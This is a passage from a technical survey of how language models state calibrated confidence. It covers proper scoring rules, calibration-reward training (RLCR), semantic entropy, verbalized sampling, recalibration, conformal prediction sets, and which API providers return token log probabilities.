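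Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with the human partly because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the model got 82.7% of the questions right, compared with the volunteer's 70.5%. If the model had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by about 28%. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, and varying the confidence cut that in half. The comparison covers only one person and a small number of questions, but it suggests that the volunteer had a better sense of which answers to doubt.

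On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this underconfidence better than overconfidence for most uses. The models may also have been following a rule of saying 25% when they couldn't know the answer, instead of estimating their chances on each question.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested newer models that answer questions as agents, and its results suggest that calibration differs between companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence range. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. These figures barely changed when the researchers buried the relevant evidence. Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale, and was close to calibrated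 in the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success on unsolved problems. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable because the model had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail, making the rest harder to rank. It also couldn't have based its forecasts on memorised information about how difficult the conjectures were.

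*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' verdicts also match their stated confidence more closely. It compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their predecessors at judging whether texts were faithful to their sources. This consistency doesn't make the stated confidence calibrated, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

### Why squared error rewards an honest number

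To train a model to state accurate probabilities, developers need a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*. It pays (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

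The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. The lowest expected penalty therefore comes from stating the true chance. With *p* = 0.7:

| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last column, the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. With this penalty, the model would do best by claiming certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

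A Brier penalty alone creates a different problem when the model also chooses the answer. An honest 70% costs 0.21 on average, whereas an answer that is deliberately wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, costs nothing. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

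Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model honestly states *q* = *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with an honest 70% now earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0.

The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. If the model states 50% for an answer with an even chance of being right, on average it gains 0.5 points for correctness and loses 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence again gets 0. With equal weights on correctness and the penalty, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more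 weight to correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it.

### Training for calibration

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was the first paper to show that a language model could learn to state its confidence in ordinary language. The researchers gave GPT-3 questions with its own answers and trained it to state a confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. The model therefore learns to imitate numbers computed beforehand, which go out of date if its abilities change.

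RLCR trains a model's answers and its stated confidence together. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and states its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another with a reward for correctness only. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. They tested both copies on HotpotQA and on six datasets that neither had trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

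| | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on unfamiliar tasks | AUROC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate network that predicts correctness | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness scored 63.0% on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the unfamiliar tasks. In both cases its ECE nearly equals its error rate, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence every time. The model trained with RLCR was slightly less accurate on HotpotQA, at 62.1%, and more accurate on the unfamiliar tasks, at 56.2%.

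Calibration therefore carried over to new tasks to some extent, but an average gap of 21 points is still large. A user who sees "80%" from such a model on an unfamiliar kind of question can't assume that the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The AUROC hardly fell, so the stated probabilities still ranked answers fairly well, and the model mainly misjudged the overall level of difficulty. Results were similar after training on maths, where the ECE was 0.10 on maths problems and 0.25 elsewhere, against 0.26 and 0.49 with a reward for correctness only. When the model was shown examples of good uncertainty analysis before RLCR, the ECE outside maths fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

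Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty seems to do little for calibration if its stated confidence never affected its reward during training.

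Later work has tried to fix weaknesses in this reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. The usual algorithm samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sampled reply states between 90% and 100%, the algorithm can favour 90% but has no 40% reply to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, and uses both values in training.

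*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that compare confidence across questions, based on how many questions the model could answer at a chosen error tolerance. With these rewards, removing the Brier term did little harm and sometimes helped. If that holds in larger models, a proper scoring rule on each answer may be less essential than the theory suggests, perhaps because a model mainly needs to learn which questions are harder than others.

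RLCR scores one answer at a time, but Damani and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's stated confidences were consistent across competing answers. They sampled several replies to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, which means the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, though the totals were lower than for the model trained only for correctness.

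## How can calibrated alternatives be obtained from a model that returns only text?

A user who sees only a model's text can ask the model for probabilities, and can also run the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Neither method is reliably calibrated on its own, and the user can measure how far off the results are only by checking them against questions with known answers.

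### Several guesses in one reply

One method needs only one call, with a prompt that asks for, say, four guesses and the probability that each is correct. The user keeps either the whole list or the top guess. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the benefit of extra guesses depended on the questions. The table shows the ECE of the top guess, averaged over their five models.

| Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
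|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| School science | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.382 | 0.365 | 0.256 |

Extra guesses helped a lot on the two datasets where the models were badly calibrated, but made little difference on trivia, where a single guess was already well calibrated.

This pattern may arise simply because the four probabilities have to share 100%. Each added guess leaves less for the top one, which would reduce overconfidence even if the model can't identify which answers are doubtful. Tian and colleagues also scored how well the stated probabilities help a user discard wrong answers first (1 is best). On the science questions, the average score was 0.735 with one guess and 0.721 with four. These scores fit the explanation, because asking for four guesses reduced overconfidence without making the probabilities better at identifying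 mistakes.

Asking for the probabilities in the same reply as the guesses also helps. GPT-3.5's ECE on the science questions was 0.065 when it gave four guesses and their probabilities together, and 0.130 when it gave the guesses first and the probabilities in a second turn.

Some faults in such a list are easy to spot, such as probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20% for competing answers, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by that total makes them sum to 100%, but the first answer's new probability of 57% may still be wrong. Padding is harder to spot because nothing in the list shows which entries are padding. In the SelfReflect tests, models often listed alternatives even when all their sampled answers agreed.

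### Repeated runs, grouped by meaning

To find out what else a model would answer, a user has to run it again. Each run needs a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat or avoid them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the question 20 times, at temperature 1 if the API allows it.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group.
3. Divide the size of each group by 20.

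In a made-up example, the question is when a certain bridge opened. Thirteen runs give 1932, five give 1930 and two give 1929.

| Answer | Runs | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 1930 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1929 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The standard error of a share *p* over *n* runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

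The model's real rate for 1932 could therefore easily be anywhere from 44% to 86%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The entropy over the three meanings is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.280 + 0.347 + 0.230 \approx 0.86 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Here the effective number of options is 2.4.

Twenty runs can miss rare answers. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing (0.95²⁰). For the same reason, entropy computed from a small sample is too low on average. A standard correction adds the number of groups minus one, divided by twice the number of runs. With three groups and 20 runs, that is 2/40, or 0.05 nats.

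Farquhar and colleagues introduced this measure and called it semantic entropy. They drew ten answers per question, and their main version weights each answer by its token probabilities. GPT-4's API didn't return token probabilities at the time, so for that model they used only the counts, as in the bridge example. On the open-weight models, where they could compute both versions, the count-only version performed about as well as the main one.

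Their method groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model checks the implication in each direction. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, so sorting 20 answers into three groups takes fewer than 57 comparisons. When the answers are years or names, simple string matching is enough to group most of them.

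A grouping error can change the result a lot. If five of the 13 runs say "March 1932" and the judge puts them in a separate group, the leading share drops from 65% to 40% and the entropy rises from 0.86 to 1.29. One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no judgement with a degree of similarity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes one such measure, kernel language entropy, which can treat two answers as related but not equal.

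Long replies need an extra step because a second sample may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

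Sampling requires a separate call for each run, though the calls can be made in parallel. Short answers use few tokens, but if a reasoning model writes 3,000 tokens before each answer, 20 runs use 60,000 tokens of reasoning. A user who wants a sentence instead of a table can paste the answers into a final prompt and ask the model to summarise them. In the SelfReflect tests, this worked better than asking for alternatives directly.

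### When every run gives the same wrong answer

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but its most frequent answer may still be false. If the bridge opened in 1930, the model would still answer 1932 in about 65% of two thousand runs, with a standard error of only 1 percentage point.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Asking the question repeatedly reveals this inconsistency. But if a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, it may repeat it every time, and the entropy is then zero, as for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method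 doesn't help with such errors.

A model's activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers, and someone with access only to the text can't use them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question put to a very small Qwen model. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, but the activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

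In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty measures, including many based on repeated answers. The tasks covered short factual answers, long articles, questions about things that don't exist, and replies that should stick to a supplied document. The link between uncertainty and error varied widely and was often weak. The researchers used three small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, so the figures may not apply to current systems. But the reason for expecting consistent errors isn't specific to small models, and Althoubi found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike.

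### What a fixed temperature does to the counts

The share of runs that give each answer also depends on the temperature, which some APIs don't let users set. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, and the first has a 65% probability at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it appears in 78% of runs, and at 0 in all of them. If the temperature is known and above 0, a user can recover the temperature-1 odds by raising the observed odds to the power of the temperature. No such formula works for a reasoning model, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning trace and therefore which arguments lead to the answer.

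Sometimes no permitted temperature produces any variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across tasks of this kind, the gap between the top two logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split, the temperature *T* would have to satisfy

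$$\frac{14}{T} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

This gives a temperature of about 16.5, but the API's maximum was 2. If a factual question produces a gap that large, 20 runs will show only one answer, even if the second most likely answer is correct.

Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to imitate survey respondents, each with a given age, education, party and other traits. When the prompt stayed the same, 57% of respondent-question pairs got the same answer in all 50 calls. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls produced more variety and reduced the error against real American survey results by 21%. But the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to wording and order, so the share of calls giving each answer no longer describes how the model answers any one prompt.

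### Exploring the options before stating a number

A model can also explore the alternatives within a single reply. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether this improves the confidence the model states at the end. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek R1, and 270 questions from five datasets of facts and maths. The prompt told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. Whenever the model stopped before using a set number of tokens, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

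For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which used about as many tokens as a short trace.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

Without reasoning, the stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. About 200 tokens of reasoning improved it considerably, but the repeated answers were still better at flagging errors. The two AUROC figures aren't strictly comparable, because each was computed on that method's own answers, and the answers given with reasoning were right more often.

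On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, close to semantic entropy's 0.89. So the better confidence scores didn't come only from better answers. On maths questions, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy.

Podolak and Verma then asked where the information in DeepSeek's stated confidence came from. They gave the traces, without the stated confidence, to another model, GPT-4o-mini. It listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give, and the researchers used the spread of its prediction as a measure of uncertainty. With traces of 3,400 tokens, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

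They conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, and that its final number summarises the alternatives it has written down. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that a long trace contains most of the useful information. The researchers helped the reader by adding the correct answer to its list of candidates even when the trace didn't mention it. The two scores also agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.57), so the reader wasn't simply recovering DeepSeek's number. An AUROC of 0.66 on facts without any reasoning is above chance, which fits the stored assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found inside Gemma.

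It makes little difference to a user whether a confidence estimate comes from the model's activations or its reasoning trace. If the trace is visible, a second model can estimate the confidence from it. If the provider hides the trace, the user can ask for the candidates and the evidence for each in the reply. Reasoning alone may not be enough, since Tian and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning before a stated confidence. However, they used older models that hadn't learned to produce long traces, and they asked for the confidence only in a second turn.

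The model's stated confidences still need correcting afterwards. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek's average stated confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. The difference is useful, but 80% is far too high for answers that are all wrong.

### Varied responses with probabilities

Chat models tend to return the same few answers to a request for a joke or a story, even though many others would be good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to the people whose ratings guide preference training. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness scores, the raters tended to find the more typical reply (the one a base model gave a higher probability) more helpful.

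This preference sharpens the distribution. Suppose the reward for a reply *y* includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of its original probability. Among equally good replies, the earlier formula for preference training, with β as before, then becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponent is 3, two equally good jokes with original probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 77% and 23%.

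Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which a prompt asks the model for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. For more unusual results, the prompt can ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10. One call produces all five responses, but quality tends to fall as the list gets longer.

Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list, even without probabilities. On a scale where 100 means maximum diversity, GPT-4.1's jokes scored 27.0 when it wrote them one at a time, 58.0 when it listed five per call, and 60.2 when the list included probabilities. The probabilities seemed to matter more for poems. People rated pairs of poems from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.90 for poems written one at a time, 2.07 for listed poems, and 2.39 for poems listed with probabilities.

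*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

The probabilities on such a list are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to name US states with probabilities, averaged the numbers over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. It would be 0.44 if every state had the same probability.

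So the numbers roughly tracked how much people write about each state. They can't be the chance that an answer is right, because every state is a right answer. They also don't give the share of runs in which the models would name each state. When the models named one state at a time, they kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas, and the divergence from the web frequencies was about 15.

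On questions with one right answer, the method finds that answer in one call about as often as five separate calls do. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 300 questions from SimpleQA. On average, at least one of the five answers listed in a single call was right on 44.8% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for five separate calls. The researchers scored only the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

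If asked about a population, the model estimates how common each answer is among those people. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the distribution of survey answers. To match the real results, 22% of the probability in that distribution would have to move, compared with 46% for one built from simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated distributions generally closer to human data across nine tasks. An accurate description of other people's answers is weak evidence about the model's own, although *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports training models to sample from the distributions they state.

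### Correcting the numbers with labelled questions

None of these methods guarantees calibrated probabilities, but a user can correct any consistent error. To do so, the user runs the chosen method on a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to the ones the model will face, and records how often the answers in each confidence range were right. The figures in this table are made up.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Corrected probability |
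|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 80–94% | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| 60–79% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Below 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

When the model later outputs 97%, the user treats it as 75%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points in the top row and 6 in the bottom row. The same approach works for repeated runs. If answers that appeared in 60–70% of runs were right 48% of the time, then 1932, whose share falls in that range, gets a probability of 48%.

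To correct the probabilities of the alternatives as well, the user has to record every guess on each list, not just the top one. Second guesses given a 20% probability may be right more or less often than first guesses given the same probability, so each position on the list may need its own table.

With fewer labelled questions, it is safer to fit a single number than a whole table. Temperature scaling, which here applies to the finished confidence scores and not to the sampling, replaces a confidence *p* with

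$$\tilde p = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

If the best fit is β = 0.5, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 80% becomes 67%. The formula leaves 100% unchanged. It also can't move a number from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't correct a stated 90% for answers that are right only 30% of the time.

Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the probabilities that models stated for a single guess. On the science questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.196–0.265 to 0.053–0.103. On trivia, where there was little miscalibration to correct, it rose slightly for three of the five models.

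Researchers also had models express confidence with a phrase such as "Almost certain" or "Likely". They first gave each phrase the probability that 123 people in a survey had assigned to it, then replaced that probability with the phrase's measured accuracy on a separate set of questions. On TruthfulQA, the change reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.241 to 0.082 for GPT-4 and from 0.376 to 0.047 for Llama 2.

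Correction changes what the numbers mean but adds almost no information about which answers are wrong. A table can also become outdated when the provider updates the model, and it may not apply to other kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues similarly found that a classifier that predicted errors from a model's activations did worse when its labelled questions came from different datasets than the test questions.

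### Sets with a guaranteed rate of success

Sometimes a user doesn't need a probability for each alternative, only a short list that is very likely to contain the right answer. Conformal prediction produces such lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the general recipe, which also works with repeated answers. For a target of 90%, it could go like this:

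1. Take 99 labelled questions and run the model 20 times on each.
2. Give each question a score of 1 minus the share of runs with the correct answer. If the correct answer never appears, the score is 1.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new question, keep every answer with a score of at most 0.80, which means a share of at least 20%.

In the bridge example, the set contains 1932 (65%) and 1930 (25%) but not 1929 (10%).

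The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, so that any order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer. Ties can only raise this chance. In general, for *n* labelled questions and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

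The guarantee doesn't require the model to be calibrated or even accurate, since a poor model just produces larger sets. It does fail if the new questions differ from the labelled ones.

The 90% figure is also an average over questions. A method that always includes the right answer on the easiest three quarters of questions, and includes it 60% of the time on the rest, reaches exactly 90%. A user with a hard question would therefore be wrong to assume a 90% chance that the set contains the right answer. The set also doesn't show how to divide that 90% between 1932 and 1930.

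For open-ended questions, a set built from sampled answers can't include an answer that never came up. If none of the 20 runs is right for 15 of the 99 labelled questions, those 15 scores are all 1. The 90th score is then also 1, so the rule keeps every possible answer, including those the model never gave, and no usable set can reach the 90% target. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) found such a lower limit on the error rate in tests of five models on six benchmarks. The sets typically missed their target when the permitted error rate was below the limit and met it when the rate was above. More runs lowered the limit because the model had more chances to give a right answer.

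Users also have to decide what counts as the same answer. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, conformal methods for text-only APIs use similarity of meaning instead of token probabilities. They guarantee that their set of answers contains one equivalent to the right answer, so the guarantee depends on how well similarity is judged.

### Which quantity each procedure estimates

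None of these procedures recovers a token probability. A user can combine them, for example by using labelled questions to correct the answer shares from repeated runs.

| Procedure | What the number estimates | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses in one reply | The chance that each guess is right, as the model states it | One short call | Overconfidence and padded lists |
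| Repeated runs grouped by meaning | The answer distribution for that prompt and temperature | 10 to 20 calls, plus grouping | A consistent error looks like certainty |
| Exploration before a stated number | The chance that the answer is right, as the model states it after reasoning | One call with hundreds or thousands of tokens | Confidence in wrong answers stays too high |
| Verbalized sampling | How common each response is in text or in a named population | One call for about five responses | Users read the numbers as the chance of being right |
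| Recalibration | The accuracy of past answers with similar scores | A few hundred labelled questions | New questions differ from the labelled ones |
| Conformal sets | No probability for single answers, but a set that contains the right one at a chosen average rate | Labelled questions, plus repeated runs for each new question | Large sets, or no right answer among the samples |

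## Which providers return token probabilities, and what reasons have they given?

Users of the most capable models need these workarounds because those models' providers mostly return only text. OpenAI returns token probabilities for some of its current models, but only when they answer without reasoning. Anthropic doesn't return them, and Google has stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models. Open-weight models are the main exception.

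| Provider | Model | Logprobs returned? | Alternatives per token | Condition | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Unclear, probably not for Astra | – | The release notes don't mention logprobs | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | Neither model can turn reasoning off | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Up to 20 | Reasoning effort set to "none" | Autumn 2026 |
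| Anthropic | Claude models | No | – | The OpenAI-compatible API ignores the request, and the native API had no field for it | Autumn 2026 (compatible API), 2025 (native API) |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Unclear | – | Google's statement covers only 3.X models | 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | No | – | Intended, according to Google | 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Yes, with interruptions | Up to 20 | Through Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses | 2026 |
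| xAI | Grok models | Yes, for some | Up to 8 | Depends on the model | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Chat model | Yes | Up to 20 | The reasoning model rejected such requests | 2025 |
| DeepInfra | Open-weight models it hosts | Yes | 1 to 20 | The request has to ask for them | Undated |
| None (run by the user) | Any open-weight model | Yes | The whole vocabulary | Software that exposes the logits | – |

The xAI and DeepSeek entries are from 2025 and may not hold for those companies' newest models.

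### OpenAI

OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and the setting "none" turns reasoning off. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for token probabilities (logprobs) at every other setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists logprobs as unsupported in GPT-6 Astra. Among GPT-6 models, developers can therefore get token probabilities only from the smaller ones, and only when reasoning is off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before GPT-6 Astra, still had the "none" setting.

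GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026. Its changelog entry describes changes to how the API handles reasoning and instructions, but doesn't mention logprobs. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* includes a sample reply from the model with an empty logprobs field, but the sample request didn't ask for logprobs, so the reply doesn't show whether the model can return them. The best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra handles logprobs the same way as its predecessor.

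OpenAI has changed its policy on token probabilities several times. Its GPT-3 API returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-4 launched without log probabilities in 2023, and OpenAI later added them to its chat models, eventually with up to 20 alternatives per token. It then withheld them from its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview in 2024.

OpenAI kept that policy for GPT-5. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported losing logprobs after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The developer had used them to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. Another user pointed out that a chat version of GPT-5, which didn't reason, didn't return logprobs either.

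Logprobs then came back without an announcement. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned them when reasoning was off, including five alternatives per token. One developer tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and found that all three returned one alternative but gave a server error when asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

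Two other error messages in the same thread are more informative. One says that reasoning models don't support logprobs, and the other reads, "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model". The second suggests that access to logprobs depends at least partly on OpenAI's permission, and not only on what its software can do.

### Anthropic and Google

As of 2025, Anthropic's native API had no field for requesting token log probabilities (logprobs). Anthropic also offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both of OpenAI's logprob fields as "Ignored". Requests that include these fields still succeed, so a program that doesn't check for the probabilities may continue without them.

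Access to Gemini's logprobs has been erratic. According to posts in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini's API at first returned only an average logprob for the whole reply. One developer then got logprobs for individual tokens from Gemini 1.5 Flash, but reached a daily limit after three calls. Others later got an error message that the model didn't support logprobs.

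In July 2025, Dong presented the official launch of logprobs on Vertex AI, which could return 1 to 20 alternatives per token. (Google has since renamed the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to LiteLLM's *VertexAI [Gemini]*.) Google's simpler developer API also returned logprobs for a few months. Around 24 October 2025, requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 models through that API began to fail. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* could find no announcement of the change, and one still got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI.

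In 2026 the restriction reached Vertex AI as well. Developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that code that had returned logprobs from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began producing an error overnight. One of them lost access on Gemini 2.5 too, though J_Kvt later wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt asked whether their absence from the newer models was a bug or a deliberate decision. Google replied that the system was working as intended and no longer returned logprobs for 3.X models, but didn't say why.

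Google gave a reason for leaving logprobs out of its newer Interactions API. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, it told a user that it had simplified this API by removing "candidates", so that developers directly get the model's top output as the single best answer. The older API returns each reply as an item in a list of candidates and stores the logprobs inside that item. Removing the list removed the place where logprobs were stored, but Google could have put them somewhere else. The change also doesn't explain why the older API, which kept its candidates, stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3.

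### Open-weight models

Companies that host open-weight models have less reason to withhold token probabilities, since anyone can download the same model and read them. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* shows how to request up to 20 alternatives per token, using DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Access to probabilities therefore depends on who hosts a model as well as who made it.

Even someone who runs a model on their own machine may see only part of the distribution, depending on the software. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, the company's TGI server returns the logprob of each generated token and of a chosen number of alternatives, but not normally the full set of logits. It returns logprobs for prompt tokens only if the operator enabled them at launch.

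Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification for model APIs, still includes a field for the number of likely tokens to return at each position. However, a provider can accept the field without returning those tokens.

### Probabilities as a separate product

OpenAI restricts logprobs but has started selling probabilities in another form. Its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, became generally available on 22 October 2026. Developers write a question and its allowed answers. The API returns the estimated probability that a condition is true, a choice from the listed options, or a score against a rubric (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In an example from Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the API returned a probability of 0.0 that a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals.

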